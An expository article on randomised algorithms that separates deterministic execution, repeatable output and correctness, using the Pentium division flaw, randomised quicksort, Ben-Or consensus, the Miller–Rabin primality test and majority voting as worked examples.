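# Whether Correct Output Requires Deterministic Execution: How Randomised Algorithms Achieve Reliability

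## The difference between deterministic, repeatable and correct

A randomised algorithm makes some of its choices by chance, which computer scientists usually picture as coin flips. *An introduction to randomized algorithms* (Karp, 1991) describes a procedure that receives a stream of random bits along with its ordinary input. Isolated examples go back to the early days of computing, but the idea became central only in the 1970s, after Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen devised a randomised test for whether a number is prime. Randomised algorithms are often faster than the best known deterministic method for the same problem, and they tend to be much simpler.

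Suppose a program must sort a shuffled list of numbers into ascending order. It picks one number at random, compares every other number with it, and puts the smaller ones to its left and the larger ones to its right. It then treats each of the two piles in the same way, until no pile holds more than one number. Two runs on the same long list will almost certainly make different comparisons, and the random choices also affect, to some extent, how long each run takes. Yet the program returns the list sorted every time, because no choice of number can put a larger item to the left of a smaller one.

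A computation can be certain to give the right answer without taking the same steps each time. An *algorithm* is a finite set of instructions for a task, such as the rules for long division. Its *input* is the data it starts from, and its *output* is what it returns. An *execution*, or run, carries out the instructions once on one input. The *specification* states which outputs are correct for each input. For sorting, the output must contain exactly the numbers in the input, in ascending order, but the specification does not restrict the steps used to produce it.

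The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* puts specification, algorithm, program code and execution on separate levels, each of which sets the standard of correctness for the levels beneath it. It also records some classical definitions of an algorithm that seem to exclude chance. The mathematician A. A. Markov required in 1954 that the instructions permit no "arbitrary choice", and Donald Knuth later required every step to be unambiguous. A coin flip can meet both requirements, because "Draw one item, each with equal probability" is a precise instruction that leaves no doubt about what to do next. One can also make all the coin flips in advance and supply them with the input, so that every step is determined. The University of Waterloo's *Definitions*, a set of course notes, treats this as essentially equivalent to flipping coins along the way, and also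 to choosing a deterministic algorithm at random and then running it.

### Fixed steps, the same output, the right output

Definitions of determinism tend to combine fixed execution with repeatable output. For example, Dalhousie University's *Prelude*, a page of lecture notes on randomised algorithms, says that the input completely determines the behaviour, so the output and running time are the same on every run. Deterministic execution, in which the input fixes every step, guarantees a repeatable output. But a repeatable output does not require deterministic execution, because different executions can produce the same output. Neither property makes an output correct, because correctness depends on whether the output meets the specification.

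A program's steps can vary even if it makes no random choices. When several processors share a job, the order in which they finish depends on timing. In *Internally Deterministic Parallel Algorithms Can Be Fast*, Blelloch, Fineman and colleagues give an example in which parallel tasks add 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 to a shared counter that starts at zero. On one run the counter passes through 1, 11 and 111. On another it passes through 10, 1,010 and 1,110. It always finishes at 1,111, since addition gives the same total in any order. They call a fixed final result external determinism, and use internal determinism for programs whose intermediate values are fixed too. The distinction depends on which values are recorded. If the add operation did not return the counter's new value, there would be no varying values to record, and the same program would count as internally deterministic. Blelloch and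 colleagues favour fixed steps because they make a program easier to debug, test and reason about, but a program with fixed steps can still contain errors.

An output can also vary between runs and be right every time, if the question has many right answers. For example, 11 and 13 are both primes with four binary digits. *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to find a large prime, which is to draw a random number of the required length, test whether it is prime, and draw again if it is not. Primes are common enough for this to work well (about one in 700 among numbers with a thousand binary digits). Two runs will almost surely return different numbers, but each will be prime because the procedure returns only numbers that pass the test. Judging the procedure by whether its output repeats would wrongly suggest that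 it is unreliable.

People sometimes want the same answer every time, for instance in cryptography or when several computers must agree. A randomised procedure is *pseudodeterministic* if it returns one fixed solution with high probability even though its steps vary. Eran Gat and Shafi Goldwasser asked whether an efficient pseudodeterministic procedure exists for finding primes of a given length. Chen and colleagues constructed one that works for infinitely many lengths, but left the remaining lengths open.

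### The Pentium division flaw

The standard example of a deterministic machine that gave wrong answers is Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a number theorist, noticed that it got certain divisions wrong. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) gives the worst known case as 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The correct answer begins 1.33382, but the flawed chip returned a number beginning 1.33373.

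The Pentium's division errors came from a faulty lookup table. The chip divided much as people do on paper, one digit of the quotient at a time, but in base four and with digits from −2 to 2. It chose each digit by looking up the leading bits of the divisor and the current remainder in a table of 2,048 cells. Five cells that should have held a 2 held a 0, which Intel blamed on an error in a script. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the pattern of transistors on the chip. It finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and traces them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

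In certain cases, the chip's division method can use either of two neighbouring digits, because the next digit can compensate for the choice. This led people to think that the chip could correct its own mistakes. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, shows why it could not do so here. When the chip uses 0 instead of 2, the remainder carried into the next step is nearly ten times the divisor, but all the later digits together can account for at most 8/3 times the divisor, so the quotient stays wrong. The error is not random, since the same two numbers lead to the same bad table cell on every run.

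Repeating the calculation did little to help Nicely find the cause. The same error appeared on three different Pentium machines, in several programming languages and in a spreadsheet. A different result from a machine with the older Intel 486 processor exposed it. The division algorithm was correct, but the table meant to implement it was faulty. Replacing the chips cost Intel 475 million dollars.

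Set side by side, the cases look like this:

| Procedure | Does the input fix the steps? | Same output on every run? | Does the output meet the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 on a sound chip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same division on a flawed Pentium | Yes | Yes | Never |
| Sorting around randomly picked numbers | No | Yes | Always |
| Searching at random for a prime | No | No | Always, for any number returned |
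| Comparing two files by means of a random prime | No | No | Usually |

### Probability over coins and probability over inputs

Karp credits the Latvian mathematician Freivalds with a method for comparing files. Alice and Bob each hold a long string of bits and want to know whether the two are the same without sending a whole string. They treat the strings as numbers. Alice divides hers by a prime and sends Bob the prime and the remainder, and Bob checks whether his number leaves the same remainder. Different remainders prove that the strings differ. The method can fail only when two different numbers leave the same remainder, so equal remainders are evidence of a match but not proof.

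Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a number from 0 to 15 and test whether the numbers are equal by comparing their remainders after division by a prime. If they always use the prime 7, they get a false match whenever their numbers differ by 7 or 14. This is true of 11 of the 120 pairs of different numbers, so the method is right on 109 pairs, or about 91%. Now suppose Alice instead picks a prime at random for each comparison from the ten primes below 30. If she holds 10 and Bob holds 3, the difference is 7, so the method fails only when she picks 7 and is right on 90% of runs for that pair.

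Both methods could be described as "90% accurate", but the two figures measure different things. The fixed-prime method's 91% is a *probability over inputs*, the share of pairs on which it succeeds. It is always wrong for Alice's 10 and Bob's 3. The random method's 90% is a *probability over coins*, the chance that it succeeds on a single pair when only its random choices vary. Averaged over all 120 pairs, the random method is right about 89% of the time, slightly less often than the fixed one. But its chance of failing on any given pair is at most two in ten, because no difference below 16 has more than two distinct prime factors.

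A false match is far less likely at realistic sizes. For strings of 100,000 bits and remainders of 32 bits, Karp puts the chance below one in ten thousand, whatever the two strings are. But if the prime is fixed beforehand, the method fails on some pairs of strings every time Alice and Bob repeat it.

The University of Waterloo notes define the distinction formally. Let *R* be a randomised algorithm, *x* an input and *f*(*x*) the correct answer. The error of *R* on *x* is Pr[*R*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)], where the probability is over the algorithm's coin flips alone. The *worst-case error* is the largest error on any input, and the *distributional error* is the average error when inputs come from a stated distribution. In the small example, the fixed prime has a worst-case error of 100% and a distributional error of 9%, while the random prime has 20% and 11%. According to the notes, the worst-case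 error equals the largest distributional error that any distribution can produce. A bound on the worst-case error therefore holds for all inputs, even if someone chooses them maliciously, while a distributional error applies only to the distribution used to calculate it.

Intel and IBM disagreed on this point in the Pentium affair. Intel reported that about one in 8.77 billion random divisions went wrong and regarded the flaw as trivial. IBM, which stopped shipping Pentium machines, replied that numbers in spreadsheets are much more likely to have the bit patterns that trigger the error, so ordinary users would meet it thousands or millions of times more often. Both companies were describing the same five cells, but they disagreed about which divisions people do. Nicely thought Intel's estimate was more realistic, if a bit optimistic, and pointed out that roughly a million users had worked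 with the chip for over a year without noticing anything. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since few people would spot a quotient that is wrong in the fifth digit, and Nicely allows that the users may have been sloppy.

Two events are *independent* when one occurring does not change the probability of the other. The chance that both occur is then the product of their separate chances. If Alice and Bob compare 10 with 3 twice, drawing a prime at random each time, the chance of two false matches is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100. If they reuse the first prime, a false match on the first comparison guarantees another on the second.

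The *expected value* of a random quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Two of the eight numbers with four binary digits are prime, so each draw in a random search for one has a one in four chance of success. The expected length of the search is four draws, though a single run may take one draw or a dozen. An expected value can also hide how widely the outcomes vary. If one of the 120 pairs is chosen at random and compared ten times using the prime 7, the expected number of errors is about 0.9, but the actual number is either 0 or 10.

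### Stochastic minds

A person who adds up a long column of figures twice may get two different totals. A language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next word fragment and choosing one, may also give different answers to the same question. A *stochastic mind* is any reasoner, human or machine, that may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The term implies nothing about how often the answers are right. The random search for primes also varies from run to run, but it never returns a wrong number.

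The kind of probability behind the mistakes matters a great deal. Suppose a pupil scores 90 out of 100 on an arithmetic test. The pupil may never have understood how to borrow across a zero, which ten of the questions require, or may understand everything and slip on one question in ten, regardless of topic. Nobody could tell which from a single test. If the test were repeated, the pupil with the gap in understanding would miss the same ten questions, while the careless one would again miss about ten, but only about one of them would be a question missed the first time. Real pupils are presumably a mixture of the two, and the proportions have to be measured.

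## Randomised algorithms that never give a wrong answer

*Randomised quicksort* sorts a shuffled list by splitting it around randomly picked numbers, called *pivots*. *Randomized Algorithms* (2024), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, traces it on the list 20, 50, 70, 10, 60, 40, 30. Suppose the program picks 20 first. It compares the other six numbers with 20, which puts 10 on the left and 50, 70, 60, 40, 30 on the right. The left pile has only one number, so it is already sorted. On the right, the program picks 50, makes four comparisons, and gets the piles 40, 30 and 70, 60. One comparison puts each of those pairs in order. The list is now 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, after 12 comparisons.

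If the program had picked 40 first, and then 20 and 60, it would have needed only 10 comparisons. In the worst case, which happens about once in 79 runs, it always picks the smallest or largest number in the pile and makes 21 comparisons. All of these runs return the same list.

The proof that the program sorts correctly whatever it picks starts with short lists and works up to longer ones. A list of one number, or none, is already sorted. For a longer list, we can assume that the program correctly sorts every shorter list, whatever it picks. It picks some pivot *p* and splits the rest into two piles, which are both shorter than the original list, so it returns each of them sorted. Nothing on the left is larger than *p* and nothing on the right is smaller, so the left pile, then *p*, then the right pile is a sorted list of the original numbers. This holds whichever number *p* is, so the program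 sorts correctly on every run. The program also always stops, because every pick takes one number out of the piles.

*Cost Analysis of QuickSort* (Eberl, 2025) gives a computer-checked version of this proof. The theorem covers every list that the program has any chance of returning. It makes assumptions only about the ordering, not about how fair the random picks are. Any two items must be comparable, every item must count as at most equal to itself, and if *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* must come before *c*. Ranking chess players by who beat whom can break the last condition, since A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A.

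### How chance affects the running time

The average number of comparisons depends on how likely the program is to compare any two given items, which *Blum-style analysis of Quickselect* (2007) derives as follows. If the items are numbered by their place in the sorted list, items *i* and *j*, with *i* before *j*, stay in the same pile until the program picks a pivot from the stretch that runs from *i* to *j*. If that pivot is *i* or *j*, the program compares the two. If it lies between them, they go into different piles and the program never compares them. The stretch contains *j* − *i* + 1 items, each equally likely to be picked first, so the chance of a comparison is 2/(*j* − *i* + 1).

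In the list of seven, the program compares 10 with 70 in two runs out of seven, but it compares 10 with 20 in every run, since nothing lies between them. Adding up these chances over all pairs gives the expected number of comparisons for *n* different items:

2(*n* + 1)*H*ₙ − 4*n*, where *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

For 1,000 items this comes to about 10,986 comparisons. The worst case is 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500, which happens only if every pivot is the smallest or largest item left in its pile. The chance of that is less than one in 10^2,000. Less extreme bad runs are also rare. The University of Washington slides follow a single item and show that at least half of the possible pivots cut its pile to three-quarters of the size or less. For 1,000 items, 25 such cuts are enough to leave the item on its own. A standard bound on coin flips then shows that 166 rounds of splitting finish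 the sort in all but at most one run in 100,000. Each round takes fewer than 1,000 comparisons, so a run that finishes within 166 rounds takes fewer than 166,000. This is a loose bound, chosen to make the proof easy.

Quicksort also has a deterministic version, which always takes the first item as its pivot. On a list of 1,000 items already in order, it makes 499,500 comparisons every time. Eberl proves that the number of comparisons it makes on a randomly shuffled list has exactly the same distribution as the number the randomised version makes on any fixed list. The average of 10,986 is therefore taken over shuffled lists for the deterministic version and over random pivot choices for the randomised one. The order of the list doesn't change the randomised version's average.

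The output *A*(*x*, *r*) of a randomised algorithm depends on its input *x* and the sequence *r* of its coin flips. If the output is correct for every *x* and every *r*, as it is for quicksort, the answer will be right even if the coins are biased or broken. If a faulty random-number generator always chose the first item as the pivot, quicksort would be slow on sorted lists but would still sort them. Alice and Bob's method for comparing files is correct for every *x* but only *most* *r*, so a faulty generator could make its answers wrong.

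### Zero error and long waits

László Babai proposed the term "Las Vegas computation" in *Monte Carlo algorithms in graph isomorphism testing* (1979). His algorithms test whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. They have a small chance of reaching no decision, but any decision they reach can be checked. A *Las Vegas algorithm* is now any randomised algorithm whose output is always correct and whose running time varies by chance. Some authors also use the term, as Babai did, for an algorithm that stops within a set time and sometimes reports failure.

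Cutting off slow runs turns an algorithm with no time limit into one that occasionally answers "don't know", and rerunning it after each "don't know" restores the original kind. *Markov's inequality* limits how often a cutoff happens. Lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science apply it to quicksort to show that the chance of a run taking more than *c* times the expected time is at most 1/*c*. For *c* = 2, let the expected time be *T*. If more than half of all runs took longer than 2*T*, those runs alone would push the average above *T*, since no run can take negative time.

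Suppose a program stops any run that reaches 2*T* and starts again with new coin flips. Each attempt fails at most half the time, whatever happened before, so the chance that the program is still unfinished after ten attempts, or 20*T*, is at most 1 in 1,024. For a single run left alone for 20*T*, Markov's inequality shows only that this chance is at most 1 in 20. The restarting program needs at most two attempts on average, so its average running time is at most 4*T*. Restarting cannot introduce an error, because an abandoned attempt returns nothing. Each attempt needs new flips, because a program that reused the old ones would stall at the same place again.

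The complexity class *ZPP* (zero-error probabilistic polynomial time) contains the yes-or-no problems that some Las Vegas algorithm solves in expected polynomial time. On every input, the running time averaged over the coin flips must stay within a limit that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. By the restart argument, a problem is in ZPP exactly when some algorithm for it always stops in polynomial time, never gives a wrong yes or no, and answers "don't know" with probability at most one half on any input.

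A problem also belongs to ZPP if it has two fast randomised algorithms, one whose "yes" is always right and one whose "no" is always right. A program can run both repeatedly until the first returns "yes" or the second returns "no", and that answer must be correct. A reliable checker can likewise turn an algorithm that sometimes errs into one that is never wrong.

Unlike quicksort, some Las Vegas algorithms have no upper limit on their running time. In the random search for a four-digit binary prime, where one draw in four succeeds, the chance of still having no prime after 50 draws is less than one in a million, but no number of draws guarantees one. An endless run of failures is possible but has probability zero. Mathematicians therefore say that the search ends *with probability 1*, which is slightly weaker than saying that every run ends.

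### Choices left open

A program can also leave a choice open without attaching any probability to it. *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) introduced a programming notation for this. A *guarded command* pairs a condition with an action. The machine repeatedly carries out any action whose condition currently holds, and stops when no condition holds.

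Dijkstra's program for sorting four variables has three guarded commands, each of which swaps a different adjacent pair if it is out of order. Starting from 3, 1, 4, 2, the machine may swap either the first pair, giving 1, 3, 4, 2, or the last pair, giving 3, 1, 2, 4. Either way, the next swap gives 1, 3, 2, 4 and the one after that gives 1, 2, 3, 4.

Dijkstra states the program without a proof, but the method in the same paper provides one. The method uses an *invariant*, a relation that every step preserves, and a *variant function*, a whole number that every step lowers and that cannot fall below zero. Here the invariant is that the four variables hold the original values in some order, which any swap preserves. The variant function is the number of pairs, neighbouring or not, that are in the wrong order. Four values form six pairs, and swapping two neighbours that are out of order lowers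 the count by exactly one, so the program stops after at most six swaps. When it stops, all three conditions are false, so the values are in order. Every run from the same starting list takes the same number of swaps, because each swap lowers the count by one and the count ends at zero.

An open choice has no probabilities, so the program has no expected running time and a bad case cannot be dismissed as rare. The guarantee has to hold for the worst possible sequence of choices, which is how Dijkstra defines the meaning of a program. Another of his examples finds the position of a largest value in a list, and may return either position if two values tie for largest. Dijkstra admits that he had to overcome "a considerable mental resistance" to such programs, since on the hardware he was used to, a result that would not repeat strongly suggested a broken machine. He adds that he could never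 have found his method of deriving programs if he had insisted on deterministic ones.

An algorithm can safely leave the order of its steps open only when someone has shown that the order does not affect the answer. For example, starting from 3, adding 1 and then doubling gives 8, while doubling first gives 7.

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns the *lambda calculus*, a notation from the 1930s in which all computation consists of substituting arguments into functions. To square 2 + 3, for instance, one can add first and compute 5 × 5, or substitute first and compute (2 + 3) × (2 + 3). In 1936 Alonzo Church and J. Barkley Rosser proved that if an expression can reduce to two different expressions, both can reduce to some common expression. An expression that allows no further reduction is a final result, so no starting expression can have two different final results. The order of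 reduction can still affect whether the calculation finishes. If a function ignores its argument and returns 5, substituting first gives 5 immediately, but evaluating the argument first may never finish.

### Electing a leader among identical processors

So far, chance has made a procedure faster or simpler, but some tasks are impossible without it. Suppose that several identical processors form a ring, each able to send messages to the next, and must choose exactly one of themselves as leader. All of them run the same program from the same starting state. If they work in step and the program is deterministic, they all receive the same message at every step and enter the same next state, so if one declares itself the leader, they all do. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) describes this as the impossibility of breaking symmetry deterministically, a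 result that goes back to Dana Angluin in 1980. The obstacle is that the processors are identical. If each had a unique number, they could choose the one with the highest.

Independent coin flips can break the symmetry between processors. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, first published in 1981, gives a leader election that proceeds in phases. All *n* processors start active. In each phase, every active processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, where *a* is the number still active, and each candidate sends a marker round the ring. Every processor counts the markers that pass. If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase. If there are none, the same active processors try again.

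In a ring of four, the chance of exactly one candidate in the first phase is 4 × 1/4 × (3/4)³, or about 42%. The average number of phases stays below *e*, about 2.72, for a ring of any size, and approaches about 2.44 as the ring grows. The election can never produce two leaders, because a processor becomes leader only after counting exactly one candidate. It could in principle run forever, but the probability of that is zero. McIver (2003) notes that the FireWire standard for connecting devices uses a similar random step to elect a leader among processes that run identical code.

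The count works because every processor's program includes the size of the ring. Itai and Rodeh show that without any information about the size, correctness cannot be guaranteed either. If the processors have no common clock and must eventually halt, no algorithm can find the size of every ring with any fixed chance of success, however small. In a long enough ring, some stretch of processors will almost certainly flip the same coins and pass the same messages as a small ring would, and a processor there will halt and give the small ring's size as its answer. However, the processors only need to know the size to within a factor of two.

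### Agreement when one processor may crash

A deterministic solution can also be impossible when the processes differ from one another. In the *consensus* problem, several processes each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on one of these values. A process *decides* when it writes a value that it can never change. Messages between processes always arrive intact but may take any length of time, and one process may stop without warning. The others then cannot tell whether it has crashed or is slow.

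Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can both rule out disagreement and guarantee a decision under these conditions. Their proof follows system states that are *open*, meaning that either decision is still possible.

1. Some starting state is open. Otherwise, take a starting state that leads to 0 and one that leads to 1, and move between them by changing one process's input at a time. Somewhere along the way, a change to a single input flips the decision. If the process with that input crashes before it does anything, the others take the same steps in both cases and must reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.
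2. The system can always deliver the next waiting message and still be in an open state, perhaps after delivering some others first. Otherwise there would be a point where delivering it now forces 0 and delivering it one step later forces 1. If the extra step belongs to a different process, the two steps do not affect each other, so their order cannot matter. If it belongs to the same process, suppose that process falls silent. The others must decide without it, and their decision would have to be consistent with both outcomes.

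Applying the second point to one message after another produces a run in which every message arrives and no process crashes, yet no process ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause this, because every process must be ready to continue without any one of the others.

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, responding to an early version of the result, gave a protocol that uses coin flips. Suppose there are *N* processes, of which at most *t* may crash, where *t* is less than half of *N*. Each round has two exchanges:

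1. Every process sends its current value to all, and waits for *N* − *t* such messages. If more than *N*/2 of them carry the same value, it proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends a question mark.
2. Every process waits for *N* − *t* of these second messages. If it receives more than *t* proposals for a value, it decides on that value. If it receives at least one, it adopts the value for the next round. If it receives only question marks, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

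For example, three processes might hold the values 0, 1 and 1. One may crash, so each waits for only two messages. Suppose the second process receives 1 and 1 and proposes 1, while the other two each receive a 0 and a 1 and send question marks. If the third process then receives the proposal and the first does not, the first flips a coin. If the coin lands on 1, all three hold 1 and decide in the next round. If it lands on 0, they are back where they started, and unlucky message delays could repeat the pattern. The probability that the coin lands on 0 every time, forever, is zero.

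Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, show why the processes never disagree. Two different values cannot both be proposed in the same round, because each would need reports from more than half of the processes, and some process would have had to report both. If a process decides on 1 after receiving at least *t* + 1 proposals for it, any other process that completes the round misses at most *t* of the second messages, so it receives at least one of those proposals and adopts 1. Every process that starts the next round therefore holds 1, and all of them decide on it unless they crash. This argument holds for every sequence of coin flips and every order of message delivery.

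Termination depends on the coins. Aguilera and Toueg show that in every pair of rounds, whatever the delays, there is a chance of at least 1 in 2^(2*N*) that the coins force a decision, so the chance that the protocol never decides is zero. Their proof, published almost thirty years after the protocol, was the first complete one for the original conditions. *Verifying Almost-Sure Termination for Randomized Distributed Algorithms* (Enea, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) presents computer-generated proofs of termination for many common consensus protocols.

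A consensus protocol must satisfy three conditions. *Agreement* means that no two processes decide differently, *validity* that the decision is some process's initial value, and *termination* that every process that does not crash eventually decides. Ben-Or's protocol guarantees agreement and validity on every run, but termination only with probability 1. Aspnes explains in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* why termination is the condition that has to be weakened. Any disagreement occurs after finitely many coin flips, and every finite sequence of flips has positive probability, so disagreement can have probability zero only if it is impossible. A run that never ends can involve infinitely many flips, so it can be possible and still have probability zero. No better protocol could guarantee termination on every run, because replacing its coin flips with fixed values would give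 a deterministic protocol, which Fischer and colleagues showed to be impossible.

Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of processes, *N*, though it stays constant if at most around the square root of *N* processes can crash. The protocol also needs a majority of processes to keep working. If half of them could crash, slow messages could split the system into two halves, each of which would assume the other had crashed and decide by itself.

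*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) describes faster protocols in which processes advance at random until one is far enough ahead for the rest to adopt its value. Delays cannot stop a leader from emerging if they are fixed without regard to the coin flips, but delays that depend on the flips can hold back whichever process is about to pull ahead.

Aguilera and Toueg prove that giving all the processes a single shared coin can make the algorithm less likely to finish, even though the processes need their coins to match. If between a third and a half of the processes may crash, and the delays can depend on everything that has happened so far, the version with a shared coin has at least a one-half probability of never finishing, though it never produces a disagreement.

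The randomness can come from the network instead of the processes. *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (2025) assumes that messages arrive in a random order, and finds that every coin-based protocol it examines then works without coins after minor changes. Aspnes warns that this approach relies on assumptions about the world that may not hold in practice, whereas an algorithm whose processes flip their own coins assumes much less about the network.

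## How repetition reduces the error of algorithms that can be wrong

A *Monte Carlo algorithm* is a randomised algorithm whose output is wrong with a bounded probability. Alice and Bob's file comparison is one, and it can be wrong only when it reports a match. An algorithm that can be wrong in only one direction has *one-sided error*.

An algorithm has *two-sided error* if either of its answers can be wrong. Suppose a box holds a million yes-or-no ballots, and at least 60% of them are for the same side, but nobody knows which. A program that draws one ballot at random and reports its side will name the winner at least 60% of the time. The program has two-sided error because it can be wrong whichever side won.

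The complexity class *RP* (randomised polynomial time) contains the yes-or-no problems that some fast algorithm solves with one-sided error. If the correct answer is no, the algorithm always answers no, so a yes is proof that the correct answer is yes. If the correct answer is yes, the algorithm answers yes with probability at least one-half, so a no is only evidence. The class *BPP* (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) allows errors on both answers, but the algorithm must be right with probability at least two-thirds. Both classes require these bounds to hold on every input, with the probability taken only over the algorithm's random choices. The thresholds of one-half and two-thirds are conventions, because repeating the algorithm can raise either probability.

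### Testing whether a number is prime

Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, presented what is now the standard example of one-sided error. He adapted a deterministic test by Gary Miller that was proved correct only under an unproved hypothesis, and the result is known as the Miller–Rabin test. The test is always right when it reports that a number is composite (a product of smaller numbers), but it may be wrong when it reports that a number is prime.

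The test relies on two facts about a prime *n*, and a number that breaks either one cannot be prime. The first, Fermat's little theorem, is that *b*^(*n* − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*, for any whole number *b* from 1 to *n* − 1. The second is that if *x*² leaves remainder 1, then *x* leaves remainder 1 or *n* − 1, because *n* divides *x*² − 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors.

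For the number 221, which is 13 × 17, the test goes as follows.

1. Subtract 1 and take out all the factors of 2, which gives 220 = 4 × 55.
2. Pick a *base* at random from 2 to 219.
3. Raise the base to the power 55 and keep the remainder after division by 221. Square it to get the remainder for the power 110.
4. If the first remainder is 1, or either remainder is 220, report "prime". Otherwise report "composite".

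Step 4 works because, if 221 were prime, the 220th power of the base would leave remainder 1 when divided by 221. Each remainder is the square of the one before, modulo 221, and only 1 and 220 could leave remainder 1 when squared. So, going backwards from the final 1, either every remainder would be 1 or the first one that wasn't would be 220.

With base 174, the remainders are 47 and 220, so 221 passes. With base 137, they are 188 and 205, which proves that 221 is composite without revealing its factors, 13 and 17.

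### Why at most a quarter of the bases mislead

The composite number 221 passes the test for only four of the 218 possible bases: 21, 47, 174 and 200. Rabin proved that any composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases. Schoof (2008), in *Four primality testing algorithms*, gives a shorter proof.

The proof treats each prime factor separately. A number's remainders on division by 13 and by 17 determine its remainder on division by 221, and every pair of remainders occurs exactly once. Picking a random base for 221 is therefore the same as independently picking one for 13 and one for 17. Schoof shows that if a base is misleading, a certain power of it (the 110th, for 221) must leave remainder 1 on division by every prime factor, or remainder −1 on division by every prime factor, where −1 stands for one less than the divisor. For any one prime factor, equally many bases give 1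 and −1, so at most half of them give 1 and at most half give −1.

A misleading base is thus no more likely than a set of fair coins, one for each prime factor, all landing the same way up. For three different prime factors, that chance is 2 × 1/8, or a quarter, and for more it is smaller. For two, the chance is a half, but the share of misleading bases could exceed a quarter only if every base gave 1 or −1 for both primes, and Schoof shows that the two primes would then have to be equal. If some base gives another value for either prime, at least half of that prime's bases drop out and the share is a quarter or less. Numbers with a repeated prime factor need a separate argument, which shows that their share is at most one in five for any number above 9.

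For 221, the share of bases that give a wrong answer is well below the limit. Only 4 of the 12 non-zero remainders for 13 give 1 or −1, and only 4 of the 16 for 17, so the signs match for 8 bases out of 192. Of those eight, 221 still fails the test with 103 and 118, and the test never picks 1 or 220, which leaves four bases that can give a wrong answer.

For some numbers, the share of misleading bases is much closer to a quarter. Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988), in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*, give the example of 79,003 = 199 × 397, for which 24.8% of bases are misleading. Other numbers, such as 15,015 = 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13, have no misleading bases.

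If the program draws a fresh random base for each of *k* rounds, a composite number passes them all with probability at most 4^−*k*. For 30 rounds, this is less than one in a billion billion. A single failure proves that the number is composite, so the program can stop there. Rabin stresses that the bound holds for each composite number, not just on average, so there are none on which the test does badly. The bases must be fresh because the composite number 221 would pass every round if the program kept using 174.

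Beauchemin and colleagues also found that the numbers with the most misleading bases are easy to factor. For example, 221 fails the test with base 118. The square of 118 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 221, so 221 divides 117 × 119, but it divides neither number alone. The largest number that divides both 221 and 117 is 13, and the largest that divides both 221 and 119 is 17, which gives the factors of 221. Unless a composite number is a power of a single prime, it has at least as many bases that reveal a factor this way as misleading ones. For 221, ten bases reveal a factor and six mislead, counting 1 and 220.

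### How likely is a number that passed to be composite?

A composite number passes five rounds with probability at most 4^−5, or about one in a thousand. The probability that a number which has passed is composite also depends on what proportion of the numbers being tested are composite. In his original paper, Rabin warned against confusing these two probabilities.

About one in 355 odd numbers with 1,024 binary digits is prime. Suppose a program draws 355,000 such numbers at random and puts each through five rounds. The 1,000 or so primes all pass. If a quarter of the bases were misleading for every composite, each composite would have about a 0.1% chance of passing, so about 346 of the 354,000 composites would pass. Roughly 26% of the numbers that passed would then be composite.

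*Bayes' rule* gives the general formula. If a share *c* of the numbers tested is composite, and a composite passes with probability *e*, then

P(composite, given that it passed) = *ce* / (*ce* + 1 − *c*).

With *c* = 354/355 and ten rounds, this comes to about one in 3,000, even though *e* = 4^−10 is about one in a million. Five extra rounds more than make up for the rarity of primes, because they reduce *e* by a factor of 4^5 = 1,024, which is larger than the factor of 354.

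In practice the risk is far smaller, because for most composites far fewer than a quarter of the bases are misleading. In Rabin's experiments, every composite failed the test on the first or second base. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, analysed a program that draws random odd numbers with *k* binary digits until one passes. They proved that after a single round the returned number is composite with probability at most *k*² × 4^(2 − √*k*). For 1,024 digits, this is 2^20 × 2^−60 = 2^−40, or less than one in a trillion. Their sharper calculation for 600 digits gives a bound of 2^−75. These figures already account for the rarity of primes.

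Burthe (1996), in *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test*, completed the proof that a randomly drawn number which passes *t* rounds is composite with probability at most 4^−*t*, whatever its length. This bound does not follow from the theorem about a quarter of the bases, and Beauchemin and colleagues called the usual argument for it fallacious. It holds only because composites with many misleading bases are rare. Squaring the average error for one round does not give the error for two, because a composite that has passed once is more likely than other composites to have many misleading bases, and so to pass again.

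The averages don't apply to a number that someone else supplies, since that person may have picked a product like 199 × 397 on purpose. Beauchemin and colleagues argue that one cannot assign a probability to a number's being composite without knowing where the number came from. One can only say that if it is composite, an event with probability at most 4^−*k* has occurred.

### Taking a majority vote

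When errors can go both ways, no single answer settles the question, so the natural way to combine several runs is to take a vote. Suppose each run is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three of the runs are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856.

The vote cuts the error from 10% to 0.86%.

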